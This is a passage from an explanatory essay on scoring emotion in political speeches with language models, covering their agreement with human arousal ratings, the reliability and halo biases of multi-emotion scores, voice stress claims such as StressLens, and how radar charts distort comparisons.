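Despite these weak results, most of the models' scores reproduced the finding that opposition speakers were more aroused than government speakers. In the human ratings, the gap was 1.05 points on the nine-point scale, after adjustment for party, gender and age. It was 1.04 points in Gemini 3 Flash Preview's scores and 0.94 in Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The gaps for the two Qwen 3 models were smaller, at 0.65 and 0.70. Only Qwen 2.5 Omni's scores, with a gap of 0.23, showed no clear difference.

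Random errors largely cancel out in an average over many speeches, so scores that are inaccurate for single clips can still reveal a difference between groups. Canada changed government in 2015, during the recording period, so the same parties spoke from both sides of the House and the result can't simply reflect a model's bias for or against one party. But the models may have identified opposition speakers from their critical words and rated them as more aroused for that reason.

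In the same analysis, the models overstated an age difference by a factor of roughly two or more. Human ratings were about 0.3 points lower for speakers aged 45 to 54 than for those under 45. The gap was 0.8 points in Gemini 3 Flash Preview's ratings and about 0.6 in those of the other models compared. The match with human ratings on government and opposition therefore doesn't guarantee that the models will be right on other comparisons.

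### How much do the models listen?

One explanation for the results in parliament is that models rely too much on the words. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with short recordings. In some, actors said neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in emotional voices, and the models had to name the emotion.

Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the emotion from sound alone 34.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing, so it detected some emotion in the voice, but not much. Qwen 2.5 Omni was about as accurate, at 34.0%, but fell to 19.8% when it also received the transcript. The neutral words seem to have outweighed the emotional cues in the voice. On recordings without words, such as laughs and sighs, no model exceeded 22.7%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 32.6%.

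These results are compatible with Licht's success in the studio, although some of Chen and colleagues' recordings also came from RAVDESS. Licht's models could see the actors, and judging how strong an emotion is may be easier than naming it. The two sentences in RAVDESS give no clue to the emotion, so a model that rates its intensity well must be using the voice or the face. In a real debate, the meaning of every sentence can distract the model from the delivery.

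No published study appears to have retested the scoring of arousal in political speeches with models newer than Gemini 3 Flash Preview, so the scores in the table may understate what the best current models can do. The closest recent evidence is from *What Does the Model See?* by Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026), who gave six open-weight models, including the newer Gemma 4, the same videos in different forms, such as a transcript, still frames with sound, or the video file. The videos were German-language TikTok news, user-made videos that might contain hate speech, and sitcom scenes with or without sarcasm.

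No single type of input was best for every model and task. Models given text, frames and sound together rarely did better than with the best single input. Combining them raised F1 by at least 0.02 in only 14% of comparisons, even though the models made different mistakes with text than with video and a perfect combination would have raised F1 by a median of 0.07.

The models' use of sound also varied. Removing the sound made three of the six noticeably worse at detecting sarcasm, by 0.07 to 0.16. Gemma 4 could transcribe English speech accurately, but when asked directly, it reported music in at most 2% of the news clips. Human coders had marked music in 72% of the corresponding full videos. Accurate transcription is therefore no evidence that a model notices how the speaker sounds. An analyst can check whether a model uses the voice by scoring the same clips with and without sound. If the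 arousal scores barely change, it probably doesn't.

### Checking one model against another

Dietrich's study of a Bundestag speech seems at first to give a more favourable result. The Green co-chair Felix Banaszak spoke to the German parliament for about four minutes on energy policy in March 2026, and Dietrich split the speech into 51 segments. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the valence and arousal of each segment from the sound and the transcript, while emotion2vec analysed only the sound.

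The benchmark was a "pathos" score from a system called TRUST. Three language models judge whether emotional language is divisive (−2) or unifying (+2), and a supervising model combines their answers. Gemini's valence ratings correlated with the pathos scores at 0.66, and emotion2vec's at only 0.10. Dietrich concludes that language models capture political emotion much better than acoustic programs.

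But the benchmark came from three language models, one of which was Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, and the comparison included no human ratings of the speech. The correlation could therefore reflect tendencies that language models share. Gemini also had the transcript, so it might have produced the same result without the audio. Testing it with the transcript alone would have shown whether the audio made a difference.

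TRUST left out ten segments, such as greetings, as irrelevant, but Dietrich reports correlations for all 51. Counting the missing scores as 0 gives exactly the published mean of −0.37 and standard deviation of 0.56. If Dietrich did this, greetings that Gemini also rated as neutral probably raised the correlation.

The study contains a good example of what acoustic programs miss. When Banaszak said "Das ist wirklich peinlich" ("That is truly embarrassing"), emotion2vec classified the sentence as happy, with a valence of +0.74. Gemini gave it −0.90, which is more plausible given what the words mean.

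Dietrich also asked Gemini to name the emotion in 535 recordings by German actors, without giving it a list of emotions to choose from. Its answers matched the intended emotion only 30.1% of the time, though some mismatches may be differences in vocabulary. Gemini's average confidence was 0.82, so its confidence was little help in finding the errors.

### StressLens and voice stress analysis

The news outlet Roll Call publishes transcripts of political speeches in a database called Factba.se, with an automated voice score from a program called StressLens beside each passage. When Donald Trump addressed the United Nations on September 22, 2026, StressLens rated his opening thanks "Weak (1.003)" and a passage about tax cuts "No Signal (0.886)". The scores have three decimal places but no unit or margin of error.

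FiscalNote launched StressLens in April 2024 for investors, risk managers and lobbyists. The company says the program compares speakers with their own earlier remarks and finds visual and vocal cues of "stress, unease, or hidden intentions". Before the June 2024 presidential debate, it said on Business Wire that StressLens measures "microtremors and other unconscious factors". It added that stronger signals appear when candidates speak with more discomfort or "may not mean what they say".

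These claims are about inner states, so they are much harder to support than claims about how a speaker comes across. FiscalNote does not appear to have published a validation study or a description of the method that outsiders could test. Comparing speakers with their own normal voice is sensible, since some people always sound tense. But any long speech has passages that differ from that norm, and the cause may be a cough, a joke or a badly placed microphone.

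The idea of reading stress from tiny tremors in the voice is at least fifty years old. *Psychological Stress Evaluator* (1975), a one-page article in a trade bulletin, described a device of that name as at least as good as the polygraph at verifying the truth. In 2007, Kelly Damphousse and colleagues reported a field test of two commercial voice stress programs on people under arrest in Oklahoma. The programs detected only about 15% of those whose urine tests showed they had lied about recent drug use.

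There is better evidence that stress can change a voice. *Voice Signatures of Momentary Psychological Stress in Real-Life Environments*, a study based on recordings and participants' own reports of stress, notes that earlier research commonly found that pitch rises under stress. Researchers also measure jitter and shimmer, which are small irregularities in a voice's pitch and loudness. Most of the earlier research compared voices before and after a stressful task in an experiment, often with few participants, and the resulting models were of limited use in everyday settings.

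Even a program that detected stress perfectly would not show that a politician was insincere, because an honest minister may be tense in front of a hostile audience and a practised liar may be relaxed. FiscalNote could test the claim about stress by comparing its scores with speakers' heart rates or their own reports of stress. To test the claim about candidates who don't mean what they say, it would need statements whose sincerity is known from other evidence, and would have to score them before learning which were sincere.

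## How precise are scores on several emotions?

StressLens prints its scores to three decimal places, and an analyst can keep any number of decimal places in a language model's probability-weighted score. These digits are *spurious precision* if they show finer differences than the measurement can support. The number of meaningful digits depends on the size of the errors, and running the model again reveals only some of those errors.

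### The same answer every time

A model with its temperature set to 0 can return 7.3 for anger on every run and still be wrong, because repeating the run doesn't reveal a constant bias.

Some of the best evidence of how large such a bias can be comes from school essays. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models scored 977 practice essays for a Brazilian school exam three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Nine models reached a reliability of 0.80 with one run, and the other three needed two. But Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them, so their averages for the same essays differed by 219 points. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 changed no model's average by more than about 9 points.

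The gap did not show up in the correlations with the human scores either. These ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56 across the 12 models, because adding the same amount to every score does not change a correlation.

Combining a model's repeated answers does little to improve accuracy. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), it brought no meaningful gain for three GPT models and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Each model's answers agreed almost perfectly across runs even at a temperature of 1, with a kappa between 0.89 and 0.97.

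The spread between runs is also a poor margin of error. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o rated the same pictures 20 times, to simulate 20 participants. Its average ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal, but its ratings varied less from run to run than people's did from person to person.

To see more of the error, an analyst has to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the rating scale. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models score 11,700 texts on 16 scales, which differed in length, in whether they included negative numbers, and in whether they allowed decimals. Changing one of these features moved a text's score by an average of about a tenth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 9. Giving the models a detailed scoring guide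 made no difference.

Sentiment was the most stable of the three qualities Jo and colleagues tested. When they divided each scale into low, middle and high, changing the scale moved 8% to 10% of film reviews into another category, compared with 29% to 40% of online comments rated for toxicity. Anger may behave more like toxicity, since both run from absence to high intensity instead of between two opposites. But toxicity was the only quality of that kind in the study, so something else about the comments could explain the difference. Jo and colleagues recommend a scale without negative numbers for qualities that start at absence, and they advise checking any main finding on a second scale.

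### Good rankings and poor distances

Licht and colleagues made the most direct test of how well models place political texts on a scale. Five open-weight models, three from the Qwen 2.5 family and two from Llama 3, rated texts from 1 to 9. They rated fear of immigration in 334 survey answers about immigration, negativity towards opponents in 935 advertisements from the 2008 US Senate campaigns, and grandstanding (making political points instead of asking for information) in 3,499 statements by members of House committees. The benchmark was a set of Bradley–Terry scores calculated from human judges' comparisons of the texts in pairs.

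The plain ratings clustered heavily on a few values, and Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Models may favour some numbers because they appear more often in training text. In one large collection of such text, "25 percent" occurs about five million times, and "24 percent" or "26 percent" only about one million times. Because models favour multiples of 5 and 10, a scale from 0 to 100 adds less precision than it seems to. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) reports that models also tend to avoid the ends of a scale. This would make extreme speeches look more moderate than they are.

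Heaped scores can still put texts in nearly the right order. When the prompts contained no examples, the probability-weighted scores of Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B had rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.89 with the benchmark for advertisements. (Qwen reached 0.92 with five examples, the highest figure in the study.) But Qwen's typical error was 0.13 and Llama's was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to about 1.0 and 2.3 points on a nine-point scale.

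Part of this error may come from the benchmark, because Bradley–Terry scores measure distance by how consistently judges would choose one text over the other, and distance could be defined in other ways. But Llama scored most advertisements at 0, 0.9 or 1, which doesn't fit any sensible definition. An analyst could use Llama to find the most negative advertisements, but not to claim that one was far more negative than another.

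Probability weighting improved most of the results, but it could not fix those of Llama 3.3 70B, which put nearly all the probability on one number. The choice between pointwise and pairwise prompts also depends on whether the analyst needs to rank texts or measure the distances between them. On grandstanding, Qwen 2.5 72B with five examples had a rank correlation of 0.66 from weighted ratings and 0.56 from pairwise comparisons, but its typical error was smaller with pairwise comparisons (0.19 instead of 0.29). Pairwise prompts may have had an advantage there because the benchmark also came from pairwise comparisons.

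People don't agree perfectly on these qualities either. Experts' direct ratings of the texts correlated with the pairwise benchmark at 0.77 for fear and 0.85 for negativity. Qwen 2.5 72B's scores did at least as well, at 0.85 and 0.91.

Some of the model's apparent errors may be errors in the benchmark. Licht and colleagues chose 60 pairs of survey answers that Qwen and the benchmark put in opposite orders, all cases of strong disagreement. Four people, two of them from the research team, judged the pairs without knowing which method had ranked which answer higher. Where their combined judgment favoured one answer, it matched Qwen's order in all but one case. But the four often disagreed with one another, and such extreme cases are weak evidence about ordinary ones.

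Training a much smaller model, DeBERTa-v3-large, on human comparisons gave similar or better rankings. The table shows rank correlations with the benchmark:

| Quality | Best prompted model | Small model, 1,000 pairs | Small model, 2,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Negativity of advertisements | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Grandstanding | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

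Training helped less with distances. With 2,000 pairs, the small model's typical error was 0.19 to 0.22, compared with 0.13 to 0.18 for the best prompted ratings.

### Comparing two speeches on six emotions

Here are invented scores for two speeches on a scale from 1 to 9:

| Emotion | Speech A | Speech B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 8 | 4.5 | +3.5 |
| Fear | 7 | 4.5 | +2.5 |
| Disgust | 6 | 4.5 | +1.5 |
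| Sadness | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Joy | 2 | 4.5 | −2.5 |
| Hope | 2 | 4.5 | −2.5 |

The random error in a score depends on the standard deviation of scores across speeches and on their reliability. Let the standard deviation be 2 and the reliability 0.83 for every emotion. Both figures are assumptions, since nobody seems to have published them for emotion scores of whole speeches. A reliability of 0.83 means that 17% of the variance in the scores is random error, so

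error of one score = 2 × √(1 − 0.83) = 2 × √0.17 = 0.82

The 95% margin around speech A's anger score is 1.96 × 0.82, or about 1.6 points. The resulting interval runs from 6.4 to beyond the top of the scale, so a second decimal place would be meaningless.

The difference between two speeches' scores includes the errors of both, so its standard error is √2 × 0.82, or 1.16. At 95% confidence, the threshold for a difference is about 2.3 points (1.96 × 1.16). The speeches differ by more than this on anger, fear, joy and hope, but not on disgust or sadness.

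However, making six comparisons raises the chance of finding a false difference. If the two speeches were equal on every emotion and the errors were independent, at least one of the six differences would still cross the threshold 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% equally among the six comparisons. This raises the threshold to about 3.1 points, and only anger still differs clearly.

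An analyst who had decided in advance to compare only fear could have used the lower threshold and reported a difference. The corrected threshold still applies if the analyst compares all six emotions and then writes only about fear. The number of comparisons grows quickly with more speeches. Ten speeches make 45 pairs, or 270 comparisons across six emotions. If there were no true differences, we would expect 13 or 14 of these comparisons to cross 2.3 points, and the corrected threshold would be about 4.4.

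The results also depend heavily on the assumed reliability:

| Reliability | Error of one score | Threshold for one comparison | Threshold for six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.10 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.83 | 0.82 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.63 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

At 0.70, no emotion passes the stricter threshold. At 0.90, four do.

Published reliabilities for language models cover about this range. *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (2025) reports reliabilities mostly between 0.76 and 0.87 for repeated ratings of students' clinical reasoning. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.87 for three qualities of written conversations.

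But a single set of scores can have several reliabilities, depending on which errors the analyst counts. In Sunkavalli's essay scores, about 60% of the variance came from differences between essays on which the models agreed. Another 17% came from some models being harsher than others, 15% from models disagreeing about particular essays, and 8% from variation between runs. These shares imply the following reliabilities for a single score:

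| What could have been different | Reliability |
|---|---|
| The run, with the same model | 0.91 |
| The model, with one model scoring both essays | 0.72 |
| The model, with a different model scoring each essay | 0.60 |

An analyst should use something like the second figure to claim that speech A is angrier than speech B, rather than only that GPT-6 rates it angrier. None of the three figures includes errors that all the models share.

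Reliability also depends on how varied the speeches are. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes this problem for model ratings in general. If the error stays at 0.82 but the speeches are more alike, with a standard deviation of 1.2, reliability drops from 0.83 to 0.53. An analyst should therefore estimate the error and the standard deviation from the same collection of speeches.

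### Axes that move together

Scores for six emotions may contain much less information than six independent scores would. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the *halo effect*, in which a general impression of someone influences ratings of that person's separate qualities. Similarly, a speech's generally dark tone could raise a model's scores for anger, fear, disgust and sadness together and lower its scores for joy and hope.

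Analysts can estimate how many separate dimensions the scores contain from the correlations between them. A table of correlations for six emotions has six eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation lies along each of six independent directions. The effective number of dimensions is

(sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues)

If the six emotions are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the result is 36 / 6 = 6. If every pair has a correlation of 0.7, one eigenvalue is 4.5 and the other five are 0.3, so the result is 36 / (4.5² + 5 × 0.3²) = 36 / 20.7, or about 1.7. The result is the same if joy and hope fall whenever the other four rise, because only the signs of the correlations change.

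Speech A's high scores for anger, fear and disgust and its low scores for joy and hope could all follow from a single judgment that the speech is dark. Only the low score for sadness doesn't fit that explanation.

Correlated errors also make false differences more likely to occur together. If the errors in the six scores correlate at 0.7, the chance that at least one emotion falsely crosses the 2.3-point threshold drops from 26% to about 16%, but when any do, nearly two cross it on average. Readers may take the second as confirmation of the first, although both come from the same error.

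### Evidence of a halo effect in language models

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four models compare chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93. If every pair did, the effective number of dimensions would be about 1.1. This alone doesn't prove a halo effect, because a good chatbot may well be better on every criterion, just as an angry speech may really express more disgust.

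In *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, Li and Chaturvedi (2026) designed a test that better separates the two explanations. They divided texts into those that people had rated similarly on all criteria and those with uneven ratings, such as a fluent summary full of factual errors. A model that judges each criterion separately should do equally well on both groups, while one that follows a general impression should do worse on the uneven texts.

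All ten models tested did worse on the uneven texts for at least some criteria. For GPT-5.4 mini, which had the best overall results, correlations with human ratings differed between the two groups of texts by an average of 0.20 on news summaries and 0.09 on conversations. Telling models to ignore the other criteria did not consistently improve their results.

Scores on each axis can agree well with human ratings even when they reflect only a general impression. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) used 140 English essays, most of them by Asian learners, with ratings averaged across 12 trained people. GPT-4.1's scores for language complexity had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ratings of complexity. When the model was asked only for an overall grade, its grades had a correlation of 0.93 with the same human ratings.

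Bannò and colleagues therefore tested whether models could find an essay's own strengths and weaknesses. They put all the ratings on a common scale, subtracted each essay's average, and looked for qualities that were unusually weak or strong for that essay. On a variant of the F1 score that penalises false alarms more heavily, GPT-4.1 scored 0.34 for weaknesses and 0.32 for strengths. A single human rater scored 0.31 and 0.35 respectively, and random guessing would have scored 0.12. GPT-4.1 was about as good as one person at describing the shape of a profile, but neither was very good. Averaged over all the qualities, two people together did better than any of the three models tested.

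People show halo effects too, and it is uncertain whether models show stronger ones. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that models' halo effects were at least as strong as people's, but it compared models' ratings of Portuguese essays with people's ratings of English ones. When models and people rated the same English essays, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible of two trained raters.

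Some evidence also suggests that models can distinguish between criteria. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 separated four qualities of summaries about as sharply as experts did and far more sharply than crowd workers. However, the qualities whose scores rose and fell together were different for the models than for the experts, so a model that gives distinct scores may not draw the same distinctions as people.

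None of these studies measured the halo effect in emotion scores for speeches. The closest evidence comes from labelling short texts, where similar negative emotions are hard to separate. In *TEMPER* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 44% of angry texts as disgust, compared with 15% for human annotators, although both nearly always recognised joy and sadness. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), the probabilities that four models gave to anger, disgust, fear and sadness correlated with the human ones at only 0.24 to 0.39. An analyst who plots anger and disgust on separate axes should check that the model can distinguish them, or combine the two axes.

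Asking for each emotion in a separate request may reduce the halo effect. When a model gives all six scores in one reply, the scores it has already written can influence the later ones. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models gave lower ratings when the prompt included information about an earlier evaluation, though that evaluation wasn't part of the model's own reply. When Sunkavalli requested each essay score separately, the median halo measure across six models fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Li and Chaturvedi found no consistent advantage either way, so it is worth testing both methods on a sample of speeches before paying for six times as many requests.

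### What averaging over many speeches improves

Averages over many speeches are much more precise than individual scores. With the assumed standard deviation of 2, the standard error of average anger is 2 / √25, or 0.4 points, for 25 speeches and 0.1 points for 400. These figures include both the real variation between speeches and the random error in scoring them. With 25 speeches per party, two parties' averages must differ by about 1.1 points to show a difference at 95% confidence. With 400 speeches each, about 0.3 points is enough.

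Scoring more speeches doesn't remove a bias that affects only one party. If two parties are equally angry but one party's reputation adds half a point to its anger scores, the difference usually won't be statistically significant with 25 speeches per party, but it usually will be with 400.

Averaging does not remove the halo effect either. If a model raises its fear score whenever a speaker is angry, the party with more angry speeches will also have a higher average for fear, no matter how many speeches the analyst adds.

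Averaging the scores of several models evens out differences between them, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6's harsh scoring. But according to *The signal is the ceiling*, models tend to score texts too low regardless of which model or prompt is used.

Using human ratings to correct each model's average removes only part of the error in individual scores. In Sunkavalli's study, a correction based on 100 human-scored essays reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160.

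A change of model during a project is easier to handle. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays an average of 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 had, so switching from 4.5 to 4.6 would have made students' writing appear to decline suddenly. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would have detected four of the five version changes in the study at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, of 19 points, would have required about 100 essays.

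## How does a radar chart distort the scores it shows?

A radar chart draws the twelve scores for speeches A and B as two shapes, so a reader can quickly see which is bigger. But the area of each shape depends partly on the order in which the analyst happened to list the emotions.

Suppose the analyst puts anger at the top of the circle and goes clockwise through fear, disgust, sadness, joy and hope. Speech A, with scores of 8, 7, 6, 3, 2 and 2, forms a polygon that bulges to the right and stays close to the centre on the left. Speech B, with 4.5 for every emotion, forms a regular hexagon.

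### How the order of the axes changes the area

Lines from the centre to the corners divide a polygon into triangles, one between each pair of neighbouring axes. With *n* equally spaced axes, each triangle has an angle of 2π/*n* at the centre. If the scores on its two axes are *r*₁ and *r*₂, its area is ½ · *r*₁ · *r*₂ · sin(2π/*n*). Adding up the triangles gives

area = ½ sin(2π/*n*) · (*r*₁*r*₂ + *r*₂*r*₃ + … + *r*ₙ*r*₁)

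With six axes, the angle between neighbouring axes is 60 degrees, and ½ sin 60° is about 0.433. For speech A, the products of neighbouring scores add up to 56 + 42 + 18 + 6 + 4 + 16 = 142, so the area is 61.5. For speech B, each product is 20.25 and the sum is 121.5, so the area is 52.6 and speech A looks 17% bigger on the chart.

If the analyst instead lists the emotions as anger, joy, fear, hope, disgust and sadness, Speech A's scores in that order are 8, 2, 7, 2, 6 and 3, and its polygon becomes a three-pointed star. The products of adjacent scores now add up to only 98, and the area falls to 42.4. Speech B's hexagon does not change, so A's polygon is now 19% smaller than B's, although every score is the same as before.

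The area of the shape depends on the order of the axes because a high score adds a lot of area only when it is next to another high score. Six emotions can go round a circle in 60 different orders, not counting rotations and mirror images. Speech A's shape has a larger area than speech B's in 32 of them and a smaller area in 28. Order makes no difference on a chart with three axes, where every axis is next to both of the others, but it matters with four or more.

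Feldman (2012), in *Filled Radar Charts Should not be Used to Compare Social Indicators*, objected to charts that compare places or organisations by the area of their polygons. Moving the axes can reverse the ranking of two cases, or the apparent direction of change in one case over time. Researchers still use the area as a score in its own right. *More Issues with the Use of Radar Plots for Constructing Composite Indicators* (2026) criticises a recent article for doing so and says its author seemed to know the limitations but underestimated them.

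Area also exaggerates differences. Doubling every score makes the polygon four times as large, because it doubles both numbers in every product. A speech with 8 for every emotion has an area of 166, compared with 42 for a speech with 4 for every emotion. The ratings don't justify calling the first speech even twice as emotional, since a scale from 1 to 9 has no true zero.

Errors that affect several emotions at once have a similar effect. If a dark tone led the model to add one point each to speech A's scores for anger, fear and disgust, the chart's area with the emotions in their original order would rise by 25%, from 61.5 to 76.6.

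### Where the axes start and how far they stretch

The lowest possible score is 1, so the analyst has to decide whether the centre of the chart stands for 0 or 1. The areas above assume 0. If the axes start at 1 instead, every point moves one unit towards the centre, and the order of the emotions matters much more:

| | Axes start at 0 | Axes start at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech A, original order | 61.5 | 39.8 |
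| Speech A, new order | 42.4 | 20.8 |
| Speech B, either order | 52.6 | 31.8 |
| How much larger A is in the original order than in the new one | 45% | 92% |

Starting the axes at 1 is easier to defend, because a speech with no emotion then appears as a point. But it also puts low scores very close to the centre, and a pair of neighbouring axes adds almost no area if either score is low. An extreme example is a speech that scores 9 for three emotions and 1 for the other three. Its polygon has an area of 55.4 if the three high scores are side by side, but collapses into three lines with an area of 0 if high and low scores alternate.

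Some charts give each axis its own scale, so that the highest score for each emotion reaches the rim. With only speeches A and B on the chart, the anger axis would end at 8 and the hope axis at 4.5. Speech B would then reach the rim for sadness, joy and hope, and its area would be 15% larger than A's, even in the original order. Adding a third speech can reverse this comparison. If a victory speech scored 9 for joy and hope and low on everything else, the joy and hope axes would extend to 9, B's points on them would move inwards, and A's area would become 18% larger than B's.

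Standardised scores cause a related problem, because readers could easily mistake the longest spike on a radar chart for the strongest emotion. Aroyehun standardised each emotion separately across all the speeches from Congress, so a score is the number of standard deviations a speech is above or below the average for that emotion. This is a sensible way to find speeches that are unusual for Congress, but it doesn't show which emotion is strongest within a speech. Suppose that anger averages 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and disgust averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A speech with raw scores of 6 for anger and 2.5 for disgust would have standardised scores of 1 and 2, so its spike for disgust would be longer even though its raw score for anger is higher.

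Standardised scores can also be negative, but a radar chart can't show values below the one at its centre. The analyst therefore has to set the centre to a negative number, such as −3, and that choice changes the areas just as the choice between 0 and 1 did.

### Lines, overlaps and error ranges

In Significance, a statistics magazine, the political scientist Alexandre Morin-Chassé points out that each corner's distance from the centre is the only feature of a radar chart that depends on the data alone. The sides, angles and area also depend on the order of the categories. In his example, reordering eight fields of study turned a hat-like shape into a triangle.

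The lines between the corners are also misleading. Readers normally take a line to mean that a value changes gradually from one point to the next, as temperature does between morning and noon. No emotion lies halfway between disgust and sadness, so a point on the line joining them represents nothing. The lines can misrepresent the scores even when they are all equal. Speech B scores 4.5 on every axis, but halfway between two axes its outline is only 3.9 units from the centre, because a straight line between two corners passes closer to the centre than the corners themselves.

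Analysts often overlay two or more semi-transparent polygons. Morin-Chassé accepts that this sometimes shows a clear difference, but says the chart usually becomes crowded, with no room for the values. Speeches A and B would be readable together, but five speeches with similar scores probably would not be.

Error ranges are harder to show on a radar chart, but it is possible. CRAN's *Plotting radar plots for illustrating profiles*, a tutorial for a statistics package called superb, draws error bars along the axes for three groups of people, and lengthens the bars when readers are meant to compare the groups. But two speeches share one axis for each emotion, so overlapping error bars are drawn on top of each other. With a margin of 1.6 points on each side, that happens for five of the six emotions in speeches A and B. The analyst can shift the bars sideways, but there is less room near the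 centre, where the axes converge.

### What experiments with readers have found

The geometric distortion is certain, but we can't infer from it how often readers draw the wrong conclusion. A reader who ignores the area and reads one axis at a time will get the scores right, but will take longer.

In *Towards Adaptive Information Visualization*, Toker, Conati and colleagues (2012) showed 35 people students' marks in eight courses, both as bar charts and as radar charts. On simple questions, such as how many of a student's marks were below the class average, people took an average of 14.25 seconds with bar charts and 19.0 seconds with radar charts. The difference was smaller for people who scored high on a test of perceptual speed.

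On harder questions, which involved two students and the class average, speed did not differ significantly. Radar charts may be just as good for such comparisons, or participants may have had enough practice by then for the difference to disappear. The study provides little evidence about accuracy, because participants had unlimited time and made few mistakes.

Radar charts have also done worse than other circular designs. The University of Haifa's *Composite Indicator Visualization* page describes two experiments that Yael Albo, Joel Lanir and colleagues published in 2016, using the kind of data that goes into a national index, such as measures of information technology use. In the first experiment, the radar chart was less effective and less liked than flower charts, which have a separate petal for each measure, and charts made of circles. In the second, on changes over time, it again did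 worse than the flower chart. Neither experiment included bar charts, so the results can't show whether a circular layout is a good choice.

The most favourable evidence for radar charts comes from a different task, finding similar profiles. Mantovani, Wentzel and colleagues, in *Kiviat Defense*, gave 40 people the profiles of cancer patients on seven measures and asked them to pick the three patients most similar to a given one. One version showed each patient as a small filled radar chart in a grid, and another showed all the patients as lines across the same set of parallel axes. People made far fewer errors with the radar charts, and the advantage grew with the number of patients. With 36 patients, their choices ranked an average of 5.0 places too low with the radar charts and 10.8 with the lines.

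The result doesn't support overlaying polygons. In a pilot with five people, overlaid radar charts led to 22% more error than the parallel lines and took 49% longer. The advantage in the main experiment therefore seems to come largely from giving each patient a separate picture. Small bar charts in a grid would also do that, but the researchers didn't test them.

The order of the axes also slightly affects judgments of similarity. In *Evaluating Ordering Strategies of Star Glyph Axes* (Miller, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), 15 students sorted sets of 50 small radar charts, each with eight axes, into groups of similar charts. In some trials, the researchers placed measures with similar values next to each other, which gave smooth shapes, and in others they separated them, which gave spiky shapes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical quality of the groups was 0.69 with spiky shapes and 0.67 with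 smooth ones. The gap was widest, at 0.58 compared with 0.52, when two of the eight axes carried only noise, and it disappeared when all eight were informative.

Most of the students said they had looked mainly at the direction of the spikes, so readers may rely on area less than the critics of radar charts assume. But the students were judging which shapes were alike, and someone asked which of two speeches is more emotional might well look at size. None of these experiments tested whether reordering the axes changes how people rank two cases. The kind of order that helped the students also shrank speech A's shape, so an order that makes speeches easier to group can make the sizes of their shapes more misleading.

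### When a radar chart is a reasonable choice

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) include radar charts in their software for public health data. CDC's *Radar Charts* recommends them for comparing profiles of strengths and weaknesses on a common scale, but advises against them when there are many variables or the variables have different scales.

Radar charts also attract attention. The football analytics company StatsBomb made them popular in its field, and its article *Revisiting Radars* says they "grabbed people in a way almost nothing else did", partly because video games had already made them familiar. The article also lists their main flaws, including the effects of axis order and area and the separate scales on the axes. Someone who sees charts of the same design every week can learn to recognise a type of player from the outline, but only if the order and scales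 never change. Keeping them fixed is easier for a company with a house style than for an analyst making a single chart.

The polygon's size can be useful if high scores are good on every axis or bad on every axis. *Student-friendly radar charts* (2013), a post on the New Zealand statistics blog StatsChat, praises a student magazine that rated council candidates on six issues important to students. A high rating was always good for students, so a larger polygon meant a more student-friendly candidate, and the shape showed trade-offs between issues such as loud music and the environment.

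Even then, the shape's size gives every axis equal weight. The data journalism website FiveThirtyEight published a radar chart of Democratic presidential candidates' standing with five groups of voters. Noenthuda's blog post *The problem with spider charts* objects that the groups may differ greatly in how much they contribute to the party's support, and that nothing justifies their order on the chart.

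The size of a radar chart's polygon indicates, at best, how emotional a speech is overall, since a speech full of joy and a speech full of rage can have polygons of the same size. *Multimodal AI-based visualization of strategic leaders' emotional dynamics* (Meng, 2025) includes a radar map of Donald Trump at the time of the 125% tariff on China, in which the polygon's size means even less. Its five axes include tension (4.2), anger (3.8) and control (4.5), so a leader's polygon would grow whether he became more agitated or more controlled. Meng based the map on "hypothetical" micro-expressions (very brief movements of the face), so it is better read as an illustration of a theory than as a set of measurements.

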